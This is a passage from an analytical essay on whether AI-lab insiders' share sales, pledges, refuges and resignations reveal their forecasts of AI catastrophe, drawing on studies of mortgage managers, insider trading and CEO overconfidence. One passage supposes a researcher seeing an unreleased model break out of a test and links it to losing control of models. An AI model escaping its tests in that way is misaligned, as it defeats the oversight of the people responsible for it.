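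Holding shares is also no evidence of motive while the owner can't sell them. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company wanted to let existing owners sell some shares in the offering but was considering unusually long lock-ups, the periods in which they can't sell the rest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes a November amendment that proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each and set later dates from which owners could resell restricted stock. Those 825 million shares are about 5% of the company. For most of the rest, the first real evidence about owners' motives will come when the resale dates pass.

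### Why employees sell

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had chances to sell shares before any public offering. OpenAI arranged a $1.5 billion sale in 2024 and a $6.6 billion sale in October 2025, when investors valued the company at $500 billion. In August 2026, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reported a third sale, in which OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) had put the total cashed out by staff at the two companies at $14 billion in June 2026.

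Ordinary financial caution can explain such sums, though they could also suggest that insiders have lost confidence. An employee's salary, bonus and savings can all depend on one company, and if it fails, the employee loses the job and the savings at once. Financial advisers tell people in every industry to avoid this. Shares in a private company can also leave employees with a tax bill and no cash to pay it, according to 金融界's report. Until the company lists its shares, these arranged sales are the main way for staff to turn them into cash.

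Diversification is also compatible with wanting insurance against displacement. Take a researcher with $4 million in the employer's shares. Suppose they grow fivefold if the employer wins the AI race and lose 90% if it doesn't, while a fund that owns many AI companies triples under displacement and halves in an AI slump. Ignoring tax, the researcher would end up with:

| Choice | Displacement, employer wins | Displacement, a rival wins | AI slump |
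|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the employer's shares | $20 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Sell and buy the AI fund | $12 million | $12 million | $2 million |
| Sell and buy government bonds | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |

The employer's shares are poor insurance because they fail in the middle column, where AI has replaced the researcher and another company's AI has earned the money. The fund pays in both kinds of displacement, but the researcher has to sell lab shares to buy it. An employee who fears displacement may therefore sell more lab shares than one who never thinks about it. What sellers did with the money would be better evidence than the sales, but no public record shows this.

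Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market show how risky it can be to hold shares in a single company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, on 19 November, and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Someone with all their savings in the shares would have lost around two fifths of that money in nine days.

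Some employees have also kept shares they could have sold. OpenAI authorised more than $10 billion of sales in October 2025, and staff sold $6.6 billion. Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from Anthropic's staff in early 2026, but the staff sold less than that. 金融界's report suggests that some expected a better price after the public offering, which would be a profit motive. They have been right so far. Investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion that February, and it was still worth more than twice that after its value fell in November.

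Insurance could explain some of the unsold shares, but so could loyalty or a reluctance to pay tax. Some Anthropic staff had already promised their shares to charity, which is another possible reason for not selling.

### Shares that their owners have promised away

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth and that staff had individually pledged company shares. Vendrov, however, recalls that when Anthropic was hiring him in late 2022, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity and said that all the co-founders had made the pledge.

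The founders may have later raised their pledge from two-thirds to 80%, in which case both figures were right at the time. The recruiter could also have described the pledge loosely, or Vendrov could have misremembered. The October 2026 filing supports the 80% figure, but as a share of the founders' personal equity in Anthropic rather than of their wealth. For now the difference is small, since that equity must be nearly all of most founders' wealth.

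Vendrov agreed to pledge two-thirds of his stake, though he felt it was a bit ambiguous whether the job offer depended on his answer. If he chose freely, the pledge would suggest that he wasn't counting on that money for protection, but if it was a condition of the job, it was closer to accepting less pay.

A pledged share gives its owner less insurance, and how much that matters depends on how much the owner has left after the pledge. The following examples assume that the owner honors the pledge, invests the rest and spends 3% of it a year.

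| Owner | Stake | Pledge | Left | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founder | $14.3 billion | 80% | $2.9 billion | $86 million |
| Co-founder | $14.3 billion | Two-thirds | $4.8 billion | $143 million |
| Employee | $3 million | None | $3 million | $90,000 |
| Employee | $3 million | Two-thirds | $1 million | $30,000 |

The founder is safe from displacement under either pledge, as long as money and property rights survive. The employee goes from a comfortable income without work to one that would barely cover rent in San Francisco. An employee's pledge is therefore better evidence than a founder's that the person isn't holding the shares as insurance, even though the founder gives away thousands of times as much.

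*British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) estimates Clark's fortune at $23.3 billion after the share sale. The fifth he has not pledged would be worth about $4.7 billion, or about $470 million if Anthropic's shares lost 90% of their value.

The founders could also change their minds. The filing describes their pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the timing of any gifts is uncertain. Until a founder hands over the shares, the whole stake remains available as insurance, because a founder who needed the money could withdraw the pledge. There is no sign that any of them intends to.

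Shares already given to charity are different because the donor no longer owns them. Lichtenberg reports that 4.6 million of the 245 million shares listed under Amodei's name, just under 2%, are in donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants but can't take the money back. Amodei still votes those shares. Other founders may have given shares away without keeping the vote, in which case the table wouldn't list them. Sam McCandlish, for example, has about 10 million fewer shares than most of the others, and nobody outside the company can tell whether he donated the difference, sold it or never had it.

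Gifts like these could end up insuring other people. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, which it says could support nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, including workers affected by AI. The shares are worth about $50 billion at the price from the last private funding round. Divided equally among some 340 million Americans, that would be a single payment of about $147 each, while the family in the earlier example lost $25,000 of wages every year. The shares would have to rise about 170-fold to pay every American that much once, so the fund could do much more for a small group of displaced workers than for the public as a whole.

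## How much does a hedge reveal about the forecast behind it?

Before describing Sam Altman's guns, gold and land, Harrison Dupré wrote that AI leaders who voice fears about AGI are "putting their money where their mouths very often are". The reasoning is that anyone can claim to be worried, but people don't usually spend millions on a danger they don't believe in. How strongly they have to believe in it, though, depends a great deal on how rich they are.

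### The lowest probability that justifies a refuge

Suppose someone is thinking of buying a refuge purely to stay alive. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe that would otherwise kill them, and q the chance that the refuge would save them if it happened. Buying the refuge gives them a p × q chance of surviving when they would have died. If V is the money value they put on survival and c is the cost of the refuge, it is worth buying when

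p × q × V > c

Dividing both sides by q × V gives the threshold probability, c / (q × V).

V is the rate at which a person trades money for small reductions in their risk of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value existing lives at around $10 million each, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying. Very rich people can pay far more for the same reduction because losing the money affects them less. A hypothetical billionaire with a V of $5 billion would pay $50 million. If a refuge costs $10 million and q is 0.2, this billionaire's threshold is $10 million / (0.2 × $5 billion) = 1%.

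That 1% covers all the threats the refuge might help with combined, including pandemics, nuclear war and riots. If AI accounts for a quarter of the buyer's worry, its share is 0.25%. This assumes AI was one of the buyer's reasons, but someone who put the chance of a deadly pandemic slightly above 1% and saw no danger from AI would buy the same refuge.

The result is very different for a salaried researcher. The table uses Jones's $10 million as the researcher's V and Horn's price for a year of food for one person. The other numbers are invented.

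| Buyer and hedge | c | q | V | Threshold | AI's share, if a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaire, remote compound | $10 million | 0.2 | $5 billion | 1% | 0.25% |
| Billionaire, same compound, later resold for $8 million | $2 million | 0.2 | $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Researcher, same compound | $10 million | 0.2 | $10 million | 500%, so never worthwhile | – |
| Researcher, cabin with supplies | $200,000 | 0.2 | $10 million | 10% | 2.5% |
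| Researcher, a year's food | $1,200 | 0.05 | $10 million | 0.24% | 0.06% |

The cabin costs a fiftieth as much as the compound, but the probability of disaster that would justify buying it is ten times higher. An observer should therefore look at cost relative to wealth, since ranking refuges by price will tend to misjudge how worried their buyers are. The researcher's V is a rough guess, because Jones's figure is an average for Americans and a well-paid AI researcher would probably spend more on safety. With a V of $20 million, the threshold for the cabin would be 5%.

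All of these thresholds are minimums. A billionaire who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and one who puts it at 60% would both buy the compound, so the purchase doesn't show which estimate the buyer holds. It also doesn't show when the owner expects a catastrophe. If the owner expects to keep the refuge for 30 years, a threshold of 1% is about one chance in 3,000 per year, and the owner may have no idea which year to worry about.

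How much someone spends can reveal more than whether they buy at all. Suppose the billionaire pays $100 million for a better compound that raises q from 0.2 to 0.25. The extra $90 million raises q by only 0.05, so for survival alone it is worth paying only if the chance of catastrophe is above $90 million / (0.05 × $5 billion) = 36%. Spending that much would be striking evidence of a high forecast if the extra money all went on survival, but much of it usually goes on comfort.

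The lack of a refuge is also hard to interpret. Someone without one may see little danger, or may expect human extinction, in which case a refuge is useless because q is zero. Nate Soares would fit the second explanation.

### From a purchase to a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much learning of a purchase should change an observer's belief that the owner is worried, which could mean believing that an AI catastrophe has at least a one in ten chance. The observer multiplies their prior odds that the owner is worried by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the purchase if the owner is worried divided by its probability if they are not.

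Suppose that 20% of billionaires are worried, and that 70% of the worried and 50% of the unworried have refuges. The likelihood ratio is 70 / 50 = 1.4. The initial odds that a billionaire is worried are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Learning that the billionaire has a refuge raises the odds to 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35, so the probability rises six percentage points, from 20% to about 26%.

Among salaried researchers, refuges should be much rarer, especially among those who aren't worried. If 20% of the worried and 2% of the unworried have one, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the same 20% rises to about 71%. Counting people gives the same answers:

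| Out of 1,000 | Worried, with a refuge | Unworried, with a refuge | Share of owners who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 140 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 26% |
| Researchers | 40 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 71% |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. But the billionaire row has 540 refuge owners in 1,000, which would fit Reid Hoffman's guess of more than half. Ownership that common limits how much owning a refuge can reveal about whether someone is worried. Even if all 200 worried billionaires had one, there would be 600 owners, and only a third would be worried.

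An observer learns very little from finding that a researcher has no refuge. In the example, 160 of the 944 researchers without one are worried. That is 17%, only slightly below the observer's starting estimate of 20%. Most worried researchers can't afford a refuge or don't think it would help.

### Other reasons for owning a refuge

Anything that leads unworried people to own refuges brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Some like remote places, and some may want a shelter to show guests. Altman called his own preparations a hobby. The head of a large company may get threats and need walls, guards and a strongroom, which look much like preparations for the end of the world. Many American states tax working farmland lightly, so an owner might keep cattle to lower the tax bill and end up with a self-sufficient ranch without planning to.

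Some buyers may copy their friends, or give in to a salesman who names earlier customers, so an observer who counts each purchase as separate evidence can become overconfident. Suppose the observer starts with a 20% probability that insiders as a group have seen something alarming. Ten independent purchases, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, would raise this to about 88%. But if nine of the buyers were copying the first, the ten purchases amount to one piece of evidence, and the probability rises only to about 26%. Founders who share investors, friends and estate agents are unlikely to decide independently.

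Even a buyer who is worried about AI may not fear the disaster that observers imagine. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most over the five years to 2030, and found no consensus. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. A bunker might help with an AI-designed weapon but can't do much about disinformation, which means many people who worry about AI have no reason to buy one.

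### Are hidden acts more honest than speech?

People who treat a secret bunker as a confession assume that private acts reveal beliefs more reliably than public statements do. The usual theory of when to trust a costly act comes from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, employers can't tell productive applicants, who are worth 2 to them, from unproductive ones, who are worth 1. A unit of schooling costs an unproductive worker 1 but a productive worker only 0.5, because productive workers find studying easier.

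Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, and that this schooling costs an unproductive worker 1.5 but a productive worker only 0.75. An unproductive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying. A productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Employers can then use schooling to tell the two apart, even if nobody learned anything useful from it.

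Spence's argument assumes an audience, and a bunker meant to be secret has none. Its owner therefore has no motive to fake, which is an advantage over speech, but also never explains the bunker, so observers have to guess what it is for. The argument also requires a cost that only one type of person will accept. A compound costs the same whether or not its buyer fears AI, so buying one distinguishes fearful buyers from unafraid ones only if it costs more than an unafraid person would pay for the holidays, privacy and security, which is often not the case for billionaires.

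The private acts that outsiders know about are also rarely very private. Altman listed his supplies in front of a magazine writer. A founder who expects reporters to read the planning documents might build a shelter partly to look serious about the danger, or decide against one because it would frighten investors.

Public statements, by contrast, are clear but may not be sincere. When Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10% in September 2026, he added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that many people saw this statement, made a few weeks before Anthropic's share sale, as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Calling a product dangerous can make it sound powerful, which might raise the share price, but it could also attract lawsuits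 and regulation.

Axios answers the theory that AI warnings are marketing by pointing out that influential people in AI have given similar estimates for years. This is a good argument, especially when applied to people with nothing to sell, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has kept warning about extinction since. It is weaker when applied to chief executives, whose companies have needed investors and recruits throughout that time.

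Altman's public statement revealed more about his forecast than his supplies did. He wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. His stockpile the following year suited the virus much better than the AI, because the virus was the threat that protection could help with. Someone who saw only the gas masks would have wrongly concluded that he wasn't especially worried about AI.

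A statement is more credible when the speaker loses something by making it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a post accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon gave up equity to leave. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, adds that he would have earned the right to his stock options two months later.

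This is close to what Spence described. An employee who wasn't worried would normally stay two more months and keep the money, unless fame or another job was worth more to them. But we can't infer from the resignation what probability Coxon had in mind. Leaving didn't make Coxon any safer, so the threshold formula doesn't apply. Also, some people would refuse to work on a project they thought had even a 1% chance of killing everyone.

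### Surveys of staff and researchers

Some insiders have answered surveys about what they expect from AI, so outsiders don't have to infer everything from behaviour. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

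*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports on samples of 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults. The employees expected AI to take over an average of 75% of their work, while the public's average was 28%. Combined with an economic model, the employees' answers implied annual economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the public's implied 5.4%.

These results show much more about insiders' expectations than the reports of early Anthropic employees discussing land. They cover over a thousand people, give a date, and include a comparison group. But respondents gave up nothing by answering, people who join an AI company probably expected more of AI before they arrived, and Anthropic itself published the survey.

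The survey helps show what insiders might know that others don't. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar for staff and the public. The staff differed mainly in how capable they expected AI to become. If this pattern holds more widely, a lab employee who saves money in case AI replaces them may have better information about the models, but reasons about the job market in much the same way as everyone else.

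The largest survey on catastrophe covers AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work at frontier labs. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In one version of the question about catastrophe, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

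The survey has drawn criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One worry about any such survey is that frightened people are more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias, and AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

Who answers a survey can greatly affect the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard University gave an average of 50.5% on a similar question before it began. The paper attributes the gap between this and the earlier median of 5% partly to who chose to come, and partly to changes in the wording and the passage of more than two years. An estimate that can change this much with a different audience is shaky, but both figures are above the probability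 at which a refuge becomes worthwhile for a billionaire.

### What a hedge adds to a published number

Several leaders have given their own estimates of the risk, some in numbers and others in words. When Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) asked Dario Amodei for his "p(doom)", the chance that AI destroys humanity, he said he hated the term and then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk has said up to 20%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes a podcast in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "pretty high", though he expected humanity to rally as the danger grew. Royle's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind would say only that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "not zero".

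Estimates of the probability of AI "doom" are less precise than they look. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

Suppose Amodei bought the $10 million compound. With the billionaire's numbers from the first example, the purchase would show that he saw at least a 1% chance of some catastrophe, but he has already publicly said 25%. It wouldn't help settle whether he believes the 25%, because the compound would still be worth buying if he secretly thought the figure was 3%. The likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is therefore about 1.

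A hedge can expose someone who publicly understates the danger, but only if the risk needed to justify it is higher than their published estimate. For example, a researcher might say that the risk from AI is 1% but spend $200,000 on a cabin as a hedge against it. If the cabin makes sense only when the risk is above 10%, either the researcher's real estimate is higher or there is another reason for the cabin. A billionaire's shelter will rarely create a conflict like this. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom from AI is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust, so if he built a shelter, he could say it was for the nuclear risk.

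If Amodei built a refuge because of AI, it would suggest that he thinks some of the disasters covered by his 25% estimate are survivable, but it would add nothing else to that estimate.

### The acts that would tell us most

A hedge would reveal the most about the forecast behind it if it were expensive relative to the person's wealth, specific to AI, new, and made after the person learned something non-public. Most documented cases lack at least two of these features.

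| Act | Cost relative to wealth | Specific to AI? | When | After non-public information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel buys land in New Zealand | Small | No | 2015 | No sign of it |
| Altman stocks up | Small | Partly, with a virus first | By 2016 | Little to know yet |
| Soares stops adding to his pension | Moderate | Yes | About 2016 | No |
| Zuckerberg builds a shelter on Kauai | Small | No reason given | Reported in 2023 | Unknown |
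| Coxon resigns and gives up equity | Amount not public | Yes | September 2026 | Probably |

Coxon's resignation comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but it isn't a hedge, and it left Coxon with less protection against displacement. A private hedge might meet all four if a researcher saw the test results for an unreleased model and, within a week, borrowed heavily to buy a sealed shelter. The loan would show that the cost mattered to the researcher, and the timing would suggest that the results prompted the purchase.

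Pay could reveal even more, because it is due on set dates. Suppose a lab offers a researcher $1 million in cash now or $3 million in four years, with the $3 million held in trust so it is safe if the lab fails. Leaving aside interest and any urgent need for cash, a researcher who takes the $1 million is acting as if the later money has less than a one in three chance of being useful to them. The choice gives both a probability and a deadline, while a bunker gives neither. It still wouldn't distinguish a researcher who expects to be dead by then from one who expects AI to have made money unnecessary.

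New hedges are more informative because few people buy a refuge in any particular month for ordinary reasons. Suppose 400 of a lab's 2,000 researchers have just seen something alarming. If 5% of them buy a refuge within a month, compared with 0.2% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 25, and someone who bought that month would have an 86% chance of being one of the 400.

Yet if nobody at the lab had seen anything alarming, about four of the 2,000 would still buy a refuge that month. A reporter who found one of them could write the same article in either case. Only the total would differ, with about 23 purchases instead of four, so an observer would need to know how many people across the whole lab bought refuges that month and how many usually did before.

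## Have insiders' private choices revealed what was coming in other fields?

Economists have studied the private choices of one group of insiders, the people who turned American mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks pooled home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments, a business called securitisation. After house prices collapsed, many people suspected that those who ran this business had seen the crash coming and carried on for the bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested that suspicion by examining what such people had done with their own homes.

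### Mortgage managers and their own homes

Managers' decisions about their own homes are a good test of whether they expected a crash, because a home was a large part of even a well-paid manager's wealth and no bonus depended on buying one. A manager who expected a crash had good reason to sell a spare house, or at least not to buy another.

Cheng and colleagues sampled 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the registration list for the industry's largest conference in early 2006. They used public records to find which homes the managers had bought and sold between 2000 and 2010. They compared the managers with two groups that had no special knowledge of mortgages. The first was 400 analysts who covered the shares of large companies other than housebuilders, worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom. The second was 400 lawyers of similar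 age and location who didn't specialise in property.

The gap in purchases was widest in 2005, near the top of the market:

| Transactions per 100 homeowners, 2005 | Mortgage managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The managers sold fewer homes and bought more, the opposite of what people who foresaw a crash would do. After adjusting for age and the number of homes already owned, the gap in purchases between managers and analysts was too large to put down to chance. The gap between managers and lawyers could have been due to chance, and most of the differences in sales were small.

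The managers also bought most eagerly where the bubble was biggest. House prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170% between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 40%, a much larger swing than in New York. In 2004 and 2005 the gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California than around New York, although the Californian comparison covers only 52 people.

Cheng and colleagues then compared each person's home trading with keeping the homes they had owned in 2000. All three groups would have done better by not trading. Trading cost the mortgage managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. Among the managers, those who worked for firms that issued the securities did about 6 percentage points worse than those who worked for investors, even though the issuers' staff were most often accused of knowing what was coming. Managers at the firms that fared worst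 in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, also lost more on their homes than managers at the firms that fared best.

It seems unlikely that the managers saw the crash coming and bought anyway because they had money to spend and wanted a nicer house. If they had, they should have treated their bonuses as temporary and bought cautiously for their income, but their average purchase rose from 3.2 times income before the boom to 3.4 times during it. In 2007 and 2008 they also sold homes bought in the boom more often than the other groups did, frequently after losing their jobs. They didn't leave more of the risk to their lenders either, since they typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as the others did.

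As a group, the managers behaved as if they believed in the boom. An average can hide a few who saw the crash coming, though, and the records don't show the managers' other investments. Some may have bet against housing elsewhere, although that was hard to do.

Some people in the business had known that something was wrong, and emails released in later lawsuits show staff calling mortgage securities garbage. But a trader could know that the loans behind one security were terrible and still expect house prices across the country to keep rising. The trader handled the security every day, while predicting house prices meant forecasting what millions of households and their lenders would do. AI researchers face the same difficulty when they try to predict how society will respond to what a model can do.

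The managers' purchases were good evidence of their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. Anyone who had used the purchases as a forecast in 2005 would have bought near the top of the market. An observer of AI insiders therefore has to judge separately what the insiders believe and whether they are right. Even if we knew that an AI researcher had bought a shelter only out of fear of AI, that fear could still be mistaken.

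Insiders could be wrong in either direction. The mortgage managers were too optimistic about the industry that paid them, while the secret estimates that frightened Daniel Ellsberg exaggerated the danger. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some workplaces encourage groupthink, though they didn't test this. If they are right, people at an AI lab who share a fear may not have come to it independently.

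### Trades in a company's own shares

Company insiders have a much better record with their own employers' shares. Insiders in this research are senior officers, directors and anyone who owns more than 10% of the company, all of whom must report their trades to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (Lakonishok and Lee, 2001) studied more than a million of these trades between 1975 and 1995. Each April, it ranked companies by how much managers had bought and sold over the previous six months. Over the following year, the companies with the heaviest buying beat those with the heaviest selling by 7.8 percentage points. The difference fell to 4.8 points after adjusting for insiders' tendency to buy small, cheap companies, whose shares did well in that period anyway.

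Nearly all the useful information was in managers' purchases. Shares returned an average of 20.1% over the next year at companies where managers had mostly bought, compared with 16.6% where they had mostly sold and 16.7% where none had traded. Lakonishok and Lee explain that insiders have many reasons to sell, but their main reason to buy is to make money. Managers receive much of their pay in shares and need to diversify, so they sold about $8 billion a year and bought only $1.7 billion. Even when three or more insiders at one company sold large amounts, the shares did not do badly afterwards.

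Managers' purchases predicted returns mainly at small companies, which few analysts follow. Among the largest companies, those whose managers were buying did no better than those whose managers were selling. Lakonishok and Lee thought insiders at a big technology company like Microsoft were much less likely to have an edge over other investors than insiders at small companies. Anthropic, worth around a trillion dollars and closely followed by the financial press, is more like Microsoft than like those small companies.

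Some sales may be informative if they can be distinguished from the rest. Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012) did so in *Decoding Inside Information* by sorting insiders according to their trading habits. They called insiders routine traders if they had traded in the same calendar month for several years, and opportunistic traders if they had traded over the same years without a pattern.

They illustrate the difference with two directors of one large company, whose names they changed. "Mr Smith" sold shares every April, and in the month after his April 1997 sale the price rose by 3.2%. "Mr Johnson" followed no schedule and sold that December. Over the next month the company reported that it was still losing customers, a state government opened an investigation, and the shares fell by 12.6%.

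Across all companies from 1986 to 2007, buying what opportunistic traders bought and selling what they sold earned 0.82% a month more than the risks would explain, or nearly 10% a year. The same strategy with routine traders earned roughly nothing. More than half of the improvement came from separating opportunistic sales from routine ones. That could reflect prices rising after routine sales, as they did after Mr Smith's, as well as prices falling after opportunistic ones.

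An advantage of that size is valuable across thousands of trades, but an observer can learn very little from any one of them. Suppose half of the 0.82% comes from sales, and a typical share's monthly return differs from the market's by around 10 percentage points in either direction. Then an opportunistic sale raises the chance that the share does worse than the market over the next month from 50% to about 52%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, the measure used earlier for refuges.

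Cohen and colleagues also found that the most predictive trades came from long-serving insiders who lived near the company but were not its chief executive, finance chief or chairman, the people reporters watch most closely. Chief executives may know just as much and be more careful, since opportunistic trading became less common after the regulator publicised insider-trading cases. Some of the most profitable trades may not look like sales. *There's Something Fishy About Insiders' 'Other' Trades* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024) describes research on more than $3 trillion of transactions that insiders reported under a catch-all code for "other" disposals. These trades beat the market by a meaningful margin, and hardly anyone was paying attention to them.

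Nearly every founder sells shares after a public offering. Cohen and colleagues give Bill Gates as an example of a routine seller. He sold Microsoft shares on an announced schedule, so any one sale revealed little about the company. The same is true of an AI founder who follows a similar plan. An unscheduled sale by a long-serving researcher would reveal more, as would a founder's purchase of more shares on the open market with borrowed money.

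The same distinction applies to land. A ranch bought fifteen years ago can't reflect anything its owner learned last month, and adding another field to it is probably routine. A first purchase by someone who had never shown interest in the countryside would be closer to Mr Johnson's sale in December. Insider-trading law covers securities but not farms, so a researcher who has just seen alarming test results may be freer to act on them by buying land than by selling shares.

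### When a large stake shows overconfidence

Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, found that many chief executives who kept too much of their wealth in their own company were simply overconfident, though some executives who do this might know something good about the company. The study covered the chief executives of 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, using the stock options they received as pay.

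An option to buy a share for $20 when the price is $50 is worth at least $30. A cautious chief executive would normally use such an option well before it expires and invest the money elsewhere, to avoid depending too much on one company. Some chief executives repeatedly waited until the final year. If they had waited because they knew of good news, they should have made more money, but they typically ended up with less than if they had cashed in earlier and diversified.

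The chief executives who held their options late also had 65% higher odds than others of buying another company, and investors reacted worse to their deals. Over the three days around a bid, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90%, compared with 0.12% when other chief executives bid. Malmendier and Tate considered whether inside information could explain the late option holding, but thought that explanation hard to reconcile with both the personal losses and the market's reaction.

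An executive may have other reasons to hold on to options, such as postponing a tax bill or following a rule set by the board. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) checked the measure against a consulting firm's long job interviews with future chief executives. Those who later held their options to the end had scored lower on analytical skills, listening and openness to criticism, which fits overconfidence. But only nine of the 67 chief executives in the sample had held their options that long.

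A founder with nearly all their wealth in one AI lab somewhat resembles these executives. The founder may hold the stake as insurance against displacement, or because they overrate the company. The comparison is imperfect because Malmendier and Tate's late holders usually lost by waiting, while people who kept shares in the leading AI labs have so far become very rich. Founders also can't always sell when they want to.

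Overconfidence may matter more when a stake is read as a sign of safety. Malmendier and Tate cite psychological research in which people were especially overconfident about outcomes they were committed to and thought they could control. A lab's founders are committed to their company, and many believe they can steer the technology better than their rivals would. A founder who keeps every share may therefore be showing confidence in their own ability to steer it, which is weak evidence that anyone can.

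### Four conditions, and how AI compares

Four differences between company insiders' trades and mortgage managers' house purchases probably explain much of why only the trades had predictive value, although none of these researchers set out to test all four.

| Condition | Company insiders buying shares | Mortgage managers buying homes | AI insiders buying refuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Mostly within a year | Several years | Possibly decades |
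| Repeated outcomes | New results every quarter | One national crash | No AI catastrophe yet |
| Knowledge specific to the event | Their own company's sales and customers | The loans, but not house prices nationwide | The models, but not the world's response |
| Clear gain from acting | Profit if the price rises | An avoided loss, set against wanting a home | Survival, if the refuge suits the disaster |

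The time horizon matters because inside knowledge goes out of date. In Lakonishok and Lee's data, the advantage of shares that insiders had been buying shrank to 2.3 points in the second year and disappeared in the third. The returns to opportunistic trades stopped growing after about six months. A refuge isn't tied to a particular period, and what its owner knew about the models of 2026 will be of little use by 2035.

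Repetition lets people test their judgement. A finance director who misjudges one quarter gets another chance three months later, and an outsider can check the director's record. Insiders have a similar record for AI progress, since new models come out every few months, and a researcher who has predicted their abilities well deserves some trust about the next one. But nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, and skill at predicting models' abilities may not carry over to predicting a war or a collapse.

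AI insiders come closest to meeting the condition of specific knowledge. A researcher who has watched an unreleased model break out of a test knows something that almost nobody outside the company does. That knowledge is directly relevant to whether developers could lose control of a model, less relevant to whether someone will use one to make a dangerous germ, and hardly relevant to whether unemployed people will riot.

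The gain from acting also has to be clear, or few people will act and observers won't be able to tell why they did. A manager who buys shares ahead of good results makes money and has few other reasons to buy. The benefit of buying a refuge is much less certain, and the buyer may simply want a holiday home.

Lakonishok and Lee's result for the whole stock market is more encouraging for predicting large events. The market did well in the year after insiders across all companies were mostly buying and poorly in the year after they were mostly selling, a difference of more than 10 percentage points. Part of this difference arose because insiders buy after prices fall and sell after they rise, which was a good strategy in those years even without inside knowledge, but their trades still had some predictive power after accounting for this. The data cover two decades, which contain only a few separate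 booms and slumps, so the result is less secure than one would expect from a million trades. Because it combines thousands of people's decisions, the nearest equivalent for AI would be a rise in refuge purchases across several labs at once, which nobody is measuring.

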